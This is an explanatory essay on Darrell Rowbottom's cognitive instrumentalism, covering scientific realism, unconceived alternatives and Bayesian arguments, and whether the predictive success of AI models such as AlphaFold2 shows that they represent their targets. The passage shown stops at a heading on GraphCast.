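# Darrell Rowbottom's cognitive instrumentalism and the worth of AI-made scientific models

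## What does cognitive instrumentalism say about scientific theories?

Cognitive instrumentalism is the view in the philosophy of science that scientific theories are valuable mainly as tools for predicting and understanding what people can observe. Its supporters doubt scientists' claims about things nobody can observe. Darrell Rowbottom, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, set out the view in *The Instrument of Science* (2019). Since 2023, he and his co-authors have also asked what the success of AI systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows about what is inside those systems.

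### Realists and anti-realists

In 1543 Copernicus's book on the motions of the planets appeared with an unsigned preface by the theologian Andreas Osiander. Osiander wrote that astronomers cannot find the true causes of those motions, so their hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable", provided the calculations agree with observations. In *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy* (2022), the realist philosopher Stathis Psillos treats the preface as the creed of instrumentalism. Galileo disagreed with Osiander and held that the Earth really does move. Philosophers still have this argument, now mostly about things like electrons.

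Scientific realists hold that successful scientific theories are probably approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. Anti-realists deny this. Rowbottom explains in *Scientific Realism* (2019) that there is no agreed definition of realism beyond that, but he treats Psillos's definition as a good example. Psillos's realist believes that the world has a definite structure regardless of what anyone thinks about it, and that we should read theories at face value as true or false descriptions. This realist also believes that mature theories with a record of successful prediction are approximately true, which would mean that electrons, or something very like them, exist.

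A thing is unobservable when the unaided human senses cannot detect it, so rabbits are observable and quarks are not. Rowbottom concedes that the line is vague but holds that the clear cases on each side are enough to work with. In a 2019 review of the book, Ed Brandon doubts that such a vague and shifting line can support any interesting philosophical claim. Rowbottom also prefers observations that rest on stable everyday assumptions to instrument readings that only a scientific theory can interpret. Brandon objects that everyday assumptions are theories too. That objection seems right about borderline cases, such as an image from a microscope, but it does little to show that an electron is observable.

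Rowbottom rejects the no miracles argument, the best-known argument for scientific realism. Physicists use theories about invisible particles to make predictions, and the predictions keep coming out right. Realists argue that this success would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong about the particles, so the theories are probably at least approximately true. As Niiniluoto puts it in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, realists take success to indicate that theories represent unobservable reality truly, or nearly so. One of Rowbottom's reasons for rejecting this inference is the problem of unconceived alternatives, which are theories nobody has thought of that would fit the evidence as well as the accepted ones.

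### Progress without truer theories

Rowbottom holds that science makes theoretical progress mainly when it increases our ability to predict observable things or our understanding of them. He is arguing against Niiniluoto's definition of progress as theories getting closer to the truth.

In *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude* (2015), Rowbottom asks the reader to imagine that the leading physicists in some area have found its true general theory and know that they have. He thinks they may still have plenty of progress to make, although Niiniluoto's definition implies that they have none left. The true theory might require measurements nobody can take or impossibly long calculations. It might also contain so many variables that nobody could tell, without a large simulation, how changing one would affect the others.

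The remaining work need not all be engineering. Lagrangian mechanics, for example, reformulated Newton's mechanics without questioning his laws, and physicists regard it as a theoretical development. Rowbottom sees no evidence that the true theory must also be the easiest to use, and some evidence against it. For steering a ship by the stars, a model with a motionless Earth inside a turning sphere of stars is easier to use than any truer model he knows of.

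So far this only makes gains in truth unnecessary for progress. They could still be the main kind. Here Rowbottom turns to a group of chemists who can afford one of two programmes. One will give them the greatest possible predictive power and understanding of the phenomena in their field; the other will give them the true unified theory of it. Neither does much for the other's goal. They choose prediction and understanding, and Rowbottom argues that this is at least as good a choice, scientifically, as going for the truth. (He thinks it is the right one, but doesn't argue for that in the paper.)

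Mancini (2020), reviewing the book, describes a more dramatic version in which a world war has destroyed nearly all scientific records. The survivors have some university mathematics books and a physics book on atomic theory. The physics book mentions chemistry, which has been wholly lost, and string theory, which is more fundamental. Rowbottom says that if the survivors could pursue only one goal, they would naturally rebuild chemistry. But survivors of a war need medicines and fertiliser, so their choice is weak evidence about what counts as *scientific* progress. The example of the chemists is stronger because Rowbottom stipulates that they have no pressing practical needs.

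Both stories depend on the reader sharing Rowbottom's judgement. He has since argued, in *Scientific progress* (2023), that science has no overarching aims and that the standards of progress are ultimately subjective. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén agrees about the aims, but points out in his reply, *Scientific Progress*, that something without aims can still improve, as a knife does when it is sharpened. He adds that if there is something suspiciously non-objective about progress, the same is true of every claim about what is good or bad. Rowbottom's later view seems to imply that someone who cares more about truth than about prediction is making no mistake of fact.

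### The pendulum

The book's most detailed argument about progress concerns the pendulum. K. Brad Wray, a fellow anti-realist who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought this argument especially noteworthy.

Take a bob of mass *m* at the end of a rod of length *L*, at an angle θ from the vertical. The force pulling it back along its arc is

F = −mg sin θ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the minus sign means that the force points back towards the lowest point. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so F ≈ −mgθ. The force is then proportional to the displacement, which makes the motion simple harmonic, and the time for one full swing there and back is

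T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

Anyone can see from this that quadrupling a pendulum's length doubles the time it takes to swing, and that the weight of the bob doesn't affect that time.

Some numbers, which are an added illustration and not Rowbottom's: with g = 9.81 m/s², the formula gives a 1 m pendulum a period of about 2.006 seconds. If it swings out 20° to each side, the period is really about 2.021 seconds, even without friction. To get that figure one needs a series,

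T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

where θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. The error in the simple formula is less than one per cent. It would matter to a clockmaker, whose clock would lose about 27 seconds an hour. It wouldn't matter to someone wondering why a heavy bob and a light one keep time together.

Real pendulums also have air resistance, friction at the bearing and a rod with mass. Rowbottom adds such factors step by step, over 18 numbered equations, and the description gets closer to the truth. It also gets harder to use and obscures the fact that the motion is nearly simple harmonic. Wray concludes that scientists often settle for idealisations because they are better than the truer alternatives, not merely because they are good enough.

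"Predictive power" here must mean how easily we can get a prediction, since the longer equation is more accurate given the right measurements and enough patience. Rowbottom grants that one can derive the simple result from the full theory, but he argues that such derivations can be extremely hard for people to make. The pendulum example shows that a less accurate model can serve us better. But lengths, angles and periods are all observable, so the example can't show that we can do without the truth about *unobservable* things. Rowbottom needs his account of understanding to support that claim.

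### Does understanding require true beliefs?

In the 2015 paper, Rowbottom adopts a non-factive account of understanding, on which the propositions that express someone's understanding may be false. He relies on Catherine Elgin's work for this account rather than arguing for it there. In the book, he defends a particular kind of understanding, "empirical understanding", which he says we can achieve without even approximately true representations of unobservable things.

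As Mancini sets it out, the account is about understanding *why* something happens. If two theories are both empirically adequate, meaning that they are right about observable things, the one that brings a person more mental satisfaction gives that person a better understanding of why something happens. The satisfaction comes from grasping the theory, in the sense of seeing how its variables relate to one another, and from the theory being sufficient for the person's purposes.

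So truth about observable things still matters, though it must not have to be exact. Rowbottom's own example of something that helps us understand is the small-angle formula, which is slightly wrong about the period of a visible pendulum. Presumably "adequate" means accurate to within some margin, in some range of circumstances. Grasp seems to be the more demanding condition. If nobody can see how a theory's variables relate, the theory gives nobody this kind of understanding, however well it predicts. The account therefore bears directly on AI models whose workings people cannot follow.

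Satisfaction may not be a good guide to whether someone has grasped anything. Brandon complains that the chapter is more about the "eureka" moment than about what the moment is a response to. Later in the book, Rowbottom himself reports psychological experiments in which people were overconfident in their knowledge when it gave them causal explanations, particularly ones involving unobservable things. If people can feel satisfied and be wrong about having grasped anything, then the definition has to depend mainly on the grasp and very little on the feeling.

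Dellsén gives a rival account in *The Noetic Approach*, in which someone's degree of understanding is proportional to the accuracy and comprehensiveness of their model of what depends on what. He also uses the pendulum formula, which he thinks conveys a great deal of understanding because it shows that the period depends on length and gravity but not significantly on mass or the size of the swing. A realist can therefore accept everything Rowbottom says about pendulums and attribute the understanding to the formula being nearly right.

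Rowbottom's and Dellsén's accounts of understanding differ over cases like Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons keep to fixed orbits. If there are no such orbits, Rowbottom's account still allows that a person who uses them to work out why hydrogen gives off light of certain colours understands why it does, while on Dellsén's account the mistake about the orbits counts against the understanding. Rowbottom calls disagreement on this point crucial, because if understanding requires true theories, his story about the chemists describes an impossible situation. His fallback is to tell the story with predictive power alone, which would preserve the thesis about progress but leave the value of understanding tied to truth.

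### Taking talk of electrons literally

Rowbottom argues that we should take scientific talk of unobservable things literally only to the extent that it involves observable properties or analogies with observable things. He first defended this thesis about language in *The Instrumentalist's New Clothes* (2010). He reasons that people can think about what they have never perceived only in terms of what they have perceived.

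This still lets us take many claims about unobservable things literally. A property can be of an observable kind even when nobody can observe a particular instance of it. An insect too small to see might still be red, for example. If you keep halving an apple, you will eventually hold a piece too light to feel, but it is reasonable to assume that it still presses on your hand. Rowbottom thinks we can take the kinetic theory of gases literally for the same reason, since it required little information about atoms beyond their sizes. Analogies can also be literally true if we state them carefully. Electrons *move* like waves, for example, but it is a mistake to say that they *are* like waves.

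Electrons are a mixed case. Their mass and charge are arguably observable properties, if we think of them as tendencies to attract and repel. Spin, a quantum property with no real counterpart in everyday life, is not observable. So a cognitive instrumentalist may believe in something with the electron's mass and charge and regard its "spin" as a convenient fiction for explaining how it behaves.

The Casimir effect illustrates the contrast with realism. Two uncharged metal plates, very close together in a vacuum, attract each other, and experimenters have measured the force. One explanation appeals to virtual particles, which may have negative energy. But Rowbottom argues that we get our concept of energy from things like mass and velocity, and that negative kinetic energy makes no sense on that concept. A full-blooded realist and a cognitive instrumentalist expect the same force between the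 plates, but only the realist will see the attraction as evidence that virtual particles exist.

Rowbottom rejects Psillos's demand that we read theories at face value throughout. Brandon thinks Rowbottom is arguing against a position nobody holds, because physicists never asked anyone to take "spin" literally. They use the word for a property that is a bit like spinning. Rowbottom eventually argues against a literal reading on the grounds that the electron would have to turn faster than light, but that is a reason from physics, unrelated to the limits of what we can mean. This is a good objection to the example. Whether it also counts against the thesis depends on whether people can give a word like "spin" a new literal meaning through theory alone. Brandon thinks they can, and Rowbottom doubts it.

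### Truth about the unobservable

Rowbottom's boldest thesis is that scientific claims about unobservable things are probably not even approximately true, and are unlikely to change in a way that brings them closer to the truth. This goes well beyond the 2010 paper, where he presented cognitive instrumentalism as a view about meaning and defended it only as a reasonable alternative to realism.

Dalton thought the atom was indivisible, Thomson put electrons in it, Rutherford gave it a nucleus, Bohr gave the electrons fixed orbits, and Schrödinger left them without definite positions until someone observes them. Rowbottom's thesis would let us say that each model improved our grasp of what we can observe, without our having to believe that the latest one is roughly right about what we can't. A realist, by contrast, will naturally see the models as a series of steps towards the truth. When Rowbottom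 discusses Bohr's model in *Scientific Progress* (2023), he calls it a significant advance because it offered a potential explanation of hydrogen's spectrum and a way to predict unknown spectral lines of several other elements. Those reasons hold whether or not electrons orbit the nucleus.

Psillos calls the position a new "denialism", his word for the view that the unobservable entities do not exist. That seems too strong, because one can think a description of something probably isn't even approximately true without thinking that the thing doesn't exist. In 2010 Rowbottom explicitly allowed that there might be things "similar to electrons".

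### Is it a distinct position?

Rowbottom keeps the older instrumentalists' idea that the distinction between observable and unobservable things affects what our words can mean, but he drops much of the rest. The physicist Ernst Mach held that the world consists of sensations such as colours, tones and pressures, and that whatever we imagine behind them is only an aid to memory. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century tied the meaning of theoretical statements to possible experience. Rowbottom, by contrast, takes some talk of unobservable things to be literally about them. He also treats science as a tool for understanding as well as for calculating, which, as Brandon notes, removes many of the traditional objections.

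The closest living rival to cognitive instrumentalism is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen reads theories literally, but thinks that accepting one requires only the belief that it is empirically adequate. One can stay neutral about what it says of unobservable things. So van Fraassen treats the statement that there are virtual particles as a literal claim that may be true but that nobody has to believe, whereas Rowbottom doesn't think it is a literal claim at all. When a claim about unobservable things is literal, van Fraassen permits agnosticism, while Rowbottom thinks the claim is probably not even close to true. Van Fraassen also defines his position by the aim of science, but Rowbottom doesn't think science has an aim.

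Wray nevertheless finds the commitments of cognitive instrumentalism "still a bit murky". Citing Karl Popper, he says that realists also value theories as instruments, so instrumentalism must involve more than that. Psillos similarly says that if theories are true of the unseen world, it is no surprise that they are useful in the visible one.

Part of the trouble is the wording on the book's first page, quoted by Wray, where Rowbottom says only that science may reliably progress without discovering new truths about unobservable things. Many realists could accept that. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk with the same title as the book, Rowbottom (2019) makes the stronger claim that statements about unobservable things are probably not approximately true and not on their way to becoming so. No realist can accept this, and a constructive empiricist doesn't have to. Together with the thesis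 about language, it gives cognitive instrumentalism commitments that neither rival shares.

That answers the question of what the view is, but not Wray's other complaint, that many of the book's arguments count against realism without favouring instrumentalism over other kinds of anti-realism. Wray remains a constructive empiricist. Brandon, coming from the opposite side, suspects that Rowbottom differs little from a cautious realist. That may often be true in the laboratory, as with the metal plates. The difference should show when scientists must choose between a truer theory and one they can use and follow, which is the choice Rowbottom gave his chemists.

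## Why does Rowbottom doubt that successful theories are true?

Rowbottom doubts that successful theories are true mainly because scientists can only choose among theories that somebody has thought of. A theory may be better than all its known rivals and still be worse than one nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument against scientific realism in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), and Rowbottom extends it in chapter 3 of *The Instrument of Science*.

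### Stanford's argument

1. Scientists often come to accept a fundamental theory by ruling out its rivals.
2. Ruling out rivals is a good reason to believe the remaining theory only if the scientists started with all the serious candidates.
3. In the past they often didn't. Other theories fitted the evidence of the time about as well as the accepted one, but nobody thought of them until later, when scientists adopted them.
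4. So there are probably serious candidates that nobody has thought of now.

Stanford concludes that we should use our best fundamental theories as instruments without believing them. According to Wray, Stanford thinks that even Aristotle would have accepted Newton's theory if he had known about it.

The pessimistic induction is an older argument that successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Stanford's induction is about the limits of theorists' imagination. Anjan Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, argues that it creates no new problem for realists. Other realists argue that scientific communities have become better at finding alternative theories. Stanford replies in *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference* that the deepest changes in the scientific enterprise have made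 the problem worse.

A more damaging objection is that the history doesn't support step 4. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Samuel Ruhmkorff denies that we have historical evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular domains of science. Even if scientists have often missed alternatives, we can't conclude that they are missing one in atomic physics today. Ruhmkorff thinks the main challenge for realists is instead to give evidence that there probably aren't any plausible alternatives left. Realists need the same evidence to answer Rowbottom's version of the argument.

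### The argument without the induction

In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, a paper that covers the same ground as chapter 3, Rowbottom calls the appeal to induction dubious and does without it. He starts from Bayes's theorem, the rule for working out how probable a theory is in the light of some evidence. For a theory *h* and evidence *e*,

P(h|e) = P(h)P(e|h) / [P(h)P(e|h) + P(not-h)P(e|not-h)]

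Here P(h) is the probability of the theory before the evidence comes in, and P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. (All the terms take some background information for granted.)

For the theory to end up highly probable, P(not-h)P(e|not-h) must be small. We can't require P(not-h) to be small, because a good experiment should be able to win people over to a theory they strongly doubted. This happened in the nineteenth century, when a bright spot appeared in the middle of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory of light predicted. So P(e|not-h), which philosophers call the catchall, must be small. It is the probability of the evidence if some other theory is true, including theories nobody has thought of.

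Suppose, for illustration, that P(h) is 0.2, P(e|h) is 0.9 and scientists put the catchall at 0.02. The theory's probability given the evidence is then about 92%. Now someone thinks of a new theory that predicts the evidence equally well, and scientists decide that it also deserved a prior probability of 0.2. The old theory's probability then falls to about 48%, even though nobody has done a new experiment.

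Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who said that to know the catchall "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". Salmon proposed comparing a theory only with the rivals people have thought of. Rowbottom accepts that we can do this, but sees no obvious connection between doing well in that comparison and being close to the truth. Even if there is an objective fact about how strongly the evidence supports a theory, scientists would still have to estimate it. He therefore asks realists why they are confident that these estimates wouldn't change drastically if all the missing theories were discovered.

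Some alternatives may have been impossible to think of at the time because they contradicted what scientists took for granted. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, argue that if Stanford counts such cases, his anti-realism applies only to certain phases of theory change, which leaves room for modest forms of realism. The point has some force against Rowbottom too, because a theory that contradicts the background information has a prior probability of zero and so adds nothing to the catchall. But background information changes, and a realist would need some reason to expect it to stay the same.

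### Ducks, tides and missing experiments

Scientists can miss observations as well as theories, because they may lack the theory they would need to make those observations. Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who dig up an ancient civilisation in Iberia, find what look like pictures of ducks in all its temples, and conclude that ducks were sacred. Later someone finds the remains of an unknown, long-extinct animal, the rabbit, and a young archaeologist realises that the pictures could all be of rabbits. People now report seeing something different in the same pictures.

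Scientists can also be missing models. A theory like Newton's predicts little until someone builds a model of a particular system, and Rowbottom thinks its true predictive power was unclear for at least a century after Newton. If one theory really accounts for all the evidence and its rival doesn't, but people have found better models for the rival, the rival will look better supported. This makes even Salmon's modest comparison unreliable, since scientists can misjudge the theories they do have.

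Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that British scientists in the eighteenth century "saw little point in pursuing the subject further", according to the oceanographer David Cartwright, whom Rowbottom quotes. They trusted that gravity would explain the tides in any particular place once someone filled in the local details, but they hadn't thought of all the kinds of detail that mattered. Kelvin waves, for example, which the Earth's rotation holds against a coastline, were discovered considerably later. Nobody could easily have found the omission by calculation, because mathematicians struggled to solve Laplace's tidal equations for well over a century, until they had modern computers. So the shortage of workable models probably helped to hide that the explanation was incomplete.

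This is good evidence that scientists can overestimate what a theory explains. It is weaker evidence against realism, because the missing details didn't show that Newton was wrong about gravity. Cartwright himself thinks the science of the tides is close to complete at the global level, which Rowbottom finds surprising. Brandon thinks the example shows that the broad picture and the local anomalies matter to people with different interests.

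Experiments, methods and instruments can be missing as well. Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth with a torsion balance in 1798, long after Newton's death. People could arguably have thought of blind trials centuries earlier, but the first on record came in the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated claims about "animal magnetism".

One of Rowbottom's examples is David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. It apparently makes the same predictions as the Copenhagen interpretation, but physicists had used the Copenhagen interpretation to predict some of the evidence before Bohm proposed his theory. If successful predictions count for more than explanations after the fact, Bohm's theory is less well supported because it came second. There may be an experiment that would distinguish the two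 theories, and Rowbottom asks what entitles a realist to think that there probably isn't.

Rowbottom is more tentative about missing values, where values are the qualities that make a theory good. Even if scientists always prize simplicity, they may disagree about what is simple. Ptolemy let a planet move steadily as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle, while later astronomers could get a similar effect by rolling one circle inside another. Rowbottom thinks reasonable people could disagree about which is more elegant, and so about how probable each theory was to begin with.

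### How much doubt does this justify?

Rowbottom concludes in the paper that realism is unsupported and that it is more prudent to be agnostic about whether today's theories are close to the truth. Brandon finds the same agnosticism in chapter 3. But agnosticism isn't enough to establish the book's thesis, which is that claims about unobservable things are probably not even approximately true.

To reach the stronger conclusion, Rowbottom needs a reason to think that better alternatives probably exist. Stanford's induction would give him one if it worked. But according to Mancini's account of the chapter, we can't legitimately use the history of science to argue that new alternatives are either likely or unlikely. Rowbottom could say that any specific claim about the unobservable starts with a low probability because there are so many ways to be wrong. A realist would reject that low starting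 probability, and the argument from unconceived alternatives doesn't establish it.

This strengthens Wray's complaint that the arguments don't favour instrumentalism over other kinds of anti-realism. The argument in chapter 3 fits van Fraassen's neutrality about unobservable things better than it fits Rowbottom's own thesis. The argument also applies to observable things, since the archaeologists went wrong about ducks and rabbits. Rowbottom can reply that we often have other ways to check claims about observable things, but then those checks, rather than the argument, distinguish observable things from unobservable ones.

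Aleta Quinn also organised a forum on the book in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*. Leah Henderson (2023) contributed a commentary on reorienting the realism debate. In his three-page reply, Rowbottom concentrated on the commentators' criticisms, topic by topic, and regretted that the word limit kept him from discussing every comment he wanted to.

### Atomic physics from 1885 to 1930

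Chapter 4 is meant to show that cognitive instrumentalism fits how physicists worked while developing atomic theory. Mancini praises its many quotations from the physicists, but Wray says the point of one long stretch, with 22 numbered equations, gets lost in the details. He adds that the stretch may contribute nothing beyond the pendulum example, and he thinks a realist such as Chakravartty or Psillos could tell the same history in a way that supports realism.

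Bohr's model shows how easily a realist can credit a theory's success to the part that survived. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light, without any theory of what was inside the atom. In 1913 Bohr derived the formula from his model of the atom. Physicists later gave up the model's fixed orbits but kept the idea that a hydrogen atom's electron can have only certain energies. A realist can say that the model succeeded because of this idea, while an instrumentalist sees the model as a useful fiction.

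Wray still thinks that history should constrain what philosophers say about science, and he thinks Stanford uses it that way. But he doubts that a case study like Rowbottom's can do more than illustrate a point. That seems fair, although the illustration has some use against anyone who thinks instrumentalists can't make sense of the period at all.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In chapter 7 Rowbottom tries to explain why so many people find realism attractive if the arguments for it are poor. He draws on psychological research into overconfidence about explanations. A central finding is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how things work better than we do.

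*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated themselves more about mechanisms than about facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

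According to Mancini, Rowbottom concludes from this kind of overconfidence that people are inclined to find realism attractive whether or not they have good reasons for it.

Wray objects that most of the participants in the studies Rowbottom cites were Yale undergraduates and that one research group ran all the studies. The evidence for the basic illusion is stronger than this suggests. Researchers have since found it in children and in both expert and novice adults. Keil co-wrote some of this later work, but researchers working without him have found the illusion too.

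The bigger difficulty lies in extending the finding from zips to electrons. People who overestimate how well they understand a zip are still right that it has a mechanism and that an expert can describe it. Rozenblit and Keil even had an expert's description to give participants. Similarly, people could greatly overestimate how well they understand atoms even if the physicists' account of atoms was roughly right.

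*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that the illusion arises because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. That would support Rowbottom's argument, because physicists who can use a theory to make predictions might similarly feel that they know what the hidden parts are like. But physicists also have to write down and test their explanations, and in the experiments, writing an explanation down was enough to reduce people's confidence. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists catch such illusions by using formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before seeing the results. At best, then, chapter 7 explains why people would believe in realism if it were unjustified, and Rowbottom still needs the earlier chapters to show that it is unjustified.

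### Does computing help?

Computers might help solve the problem in chapter 3, because they can work through far more possibilities than people can. Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and Li (2025) discuss this in *Computational science and unconceived alternatives*, using gravitational-wave astronomy as their case study. The way astronomers search for these waves suggests a mixed answer, though the paper's own answer may differ.

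The LIGO and Virgo detectors record faint ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes, along with a lot of noise. In one kind of search, software compares the data with a large set of templates, signals that astronomers have calculated in advance. Nobody could do this by hand, so computing widens the range of *models* that astronomers can consider. But they normally calculate the templates from general relativity. If an unconceived rival to general relativity predicted a different signal, this kind of search might match it to the nearest template or, if the difference were large, miss it.

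Astronomers also run searches that don't rely on templates, which gives them some chance of noticing a signal nobody predicted. Someone would still have to think of a theory to explain it.

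## Does an AI model's predictive success show that it represents the world?

AlphaFold2 contains no sentences about proteins, so it isn't obvious what in it could be true. But it predicts very well, which realists usually take as a sign of truth. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the no miracles argument for scientific theories should accept a similar argument for AI. They don't say that either argument is sound.

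### The base rate

Even if approximately true theories usually succeed and other theories usually fail, a successful theory isn't necessarily likely to be approximately true, because approximately true theories may be rare. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 theories are approximately true, and that 90% of those 10 succeed, along with 10% of the rest. (These numbers are an added illustration.) Then 9 successful theories are approximately true and 99 aren't, so a successful theory has about an 8% chance of being approximately true. Realists could assume that approximately true theories are more common than this, but anti-realists would not accept that assumption.

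Rowbottom and colleagues therefore use a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, which brings in how often theories in a field succeed. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true, S that it is empirically successful, and R the evidence about the success rate in its field. Then

P(T|R) = [P(S|R) − P(S|not-T & R)] / [P(S|T & R) − P(S|not-T & R)]

and Bayes's theorem gives

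P(T|S & R) = P(S|T & R) P(T|R) / P(S|R)

In the paper's example, approximately true theories succeed 90% of the time, other theories succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all theories succeed. The prior probability that a theory is approximately true is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. For a successful theory the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. So the argument can work even when most theories fail.

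However, the inference from success to approximate truth doesn't work at every success rate. If we change the paper's numbers so that only 15% of theories succeed, the prior probability that a theory is approximately true falls to 0.0625, and the probability for a successful theory falls to 0.375. With the other two rates fixed, more than 18% of theories must succeed before a successful one is more likely than not to be approximately true.

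The success rate also has to describe the whole field of theories, so unconceived alternatives are a problem here too, because the sample leaves them out. Scientists can count only the theories they have, and they presumably developed those because they looked promising.

### From theories to AI models

Rowbottom and colleagues replace approximate truth with accuracy so that the argument can apply to AI. A map can be accurate, and can contain true information such as the length of the Nile, without itself being true or false. Many philosophers already regard scientific theories as collections of models, which also aren't straightforwardly true or false, so realists have little reason to object to the change.

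They have more reason to ask whether an AI model can represent anything. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a scientific model represents something only because scientists intend it to. He argued that similarity isn't enough, because any two things are similar in some way. Similarity also runs both ways, whereas a map represents a town without the town representing the map.

Rowbottom and colleagues reply that the model only has to be *about* its target, which doesn't require anyone's intentions. On the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, a brain state can be about something because of its cause, its function, or how its structure corresponds to that thing. A state of a neural network could be about something in the same way. They add that realists should be sympathetic to this view, since realists tend to believe successful theories in psychology. That is a good argument to use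 on a realist, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that AI models represent things.

The remaining change is to count everything that goes into a prediction, not only theories. Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846 using Newton's laws, estimates of masses, a model that treated planets as points, and mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of the planets that is not even approximately true. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that even the traditional argument must be about whether the representations behind a success are accurate on the whole. This makes the argument easier to apply to neural networks, in which nobody can point to a theory, but less useful to realists, who would like to know *which* parts are accurate.

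The premise of the AI version is that accurate AI models usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually don't. Its conclusion is that, given how often AI models succeed, a successful one probably represents its target accurately.

The success rate may be even harder to establish for AI than for theories. The paper's argument covers predictive AI systems used in science, and scientists mostly use the ones that work. If 95% of them succeed, the formula with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a prior of about 1.06. A probability can't exceed 1, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. Counting failed systems too would help, but researchers often don't publish them.

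### AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2 takes as input the protein's sequence and the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, which tend to fold in similar ways. A component called the Evoformer turns these into two tables of numbers, one about the sequence and its relatives and the other about how pairs of amino acids sit relative to each other. The designers call this a structural hypothesis. Another component converts the tables into positions in space and refines them repeatedly. The designers also built in some geometry, such as the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together.

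In 2020 AlphaFold2 entered CASP14, a competition in which the organisers compare predicted protein structures with experimental ones. Its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of a hydrogen atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8 ångströms.

Rowbottom and colleagues think it natural to say that AlphaFold2 would probably succeed if it represented proteins accurately and probably wouldn't if it systematically misrepresented them. They argue that its training isn't a sufficient explanation of its success, because training explains how AlphaFold2 came to be as it is, but not why a system like that predicts protein structures correctly. If it had appeared fully formed on DeepMind's servers, without training, it would predict just as well.

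This seems right, but it leaves open what the accurate representations are. AlphaFold2 is opaque, meaning that people can't follow how it gets from input to output, and the argument doesn't change that. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher who works on machine learning, points out that such models may rely on loose correlations instead of causal relationships. A model that does this could predict well without resembling its target in the ways that matter to scientists.

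In *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that generic neural networks with few theoretical constraints don't meet the conditions for scientific representation. Demanding accounts of representation require scientists to interpret a model's parts, which users of generic networks don't do. Looser accounts count the networks as representations but risk making representation trivial. Kieval thinks building theory into a network's design can solve the problem, which would favour AlphaFold2 because its design draws on geometry and evolutionary comparisons.

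The positions of atoms are unobservable, so the experiments that confirm AlphaFold2's predictions rely on theories about unobservable things. An anti-realist who doubts those theories needn't agree that AlphaFold2 predicts those positions correctly.

Rowbottom and colleagues conclude only that the two no miracles arguments "stand or fall together". They note that this may not help realists, because an anti-realist could use the AI version as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the original. If it seems absurd to infer from AlphaFold2's predictive success that it contains accurate hidden hypotheses, then the same inference about theories of electrons should look suspicious too. Rowbottom rejects the original argument, so he can defend the comparison without accepting either argument's conclusion.

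### Quasi-representations

In the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom raises two doubts about whether the 2024 argument is as plausible as the traditional one, and proposes a replacement. (Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers, and training fits their numerical settings to data.) Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) set out the new argument in full in *Explaining AI's successes*. They infer from a model's success only that it contains quasi-representations, things that would be representations if they were also about their targets.

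Suppose the cracks in a dry lake bed happen to match the streets of a town. A visitor could use a photograph of the cracks to find the station, even though they aren't a map of the town, because they aren't about it. Similarly, something inside an AI model might correspond to the weather closely enough to produce good forecasts, whether or not it is about the weather.

The old argument needed a theory of how a neural network can be about something. Someone could accept the no miracles argument for theories but reject the argument for AI because they reject that theory of aboutness. The new argument avoids this problem. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say it is weaker and therefore more plausible, and has whatever force the traditional argument has. They also say it is compatible with anti-realism and with selective realism, which is realism about only some parts of successful theories.

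They defend the argument against charges of triviality and underspecification. The lake bed suggests why people might make these charges. With enough cracks and enough freedom in matching them to streets, one could find a "map" of almost any town. It is also unclear how good the match must be, or which cracks count. One possible answer to the triviality charge, which may not be theirs, is to require that the match help produce the predictions. Changing the part of the model that corresponds to a storm should then change the storm in the forecast. Researchers have tried this on GraphCast, the model Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use as their illustration.

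### Inside GraphCast

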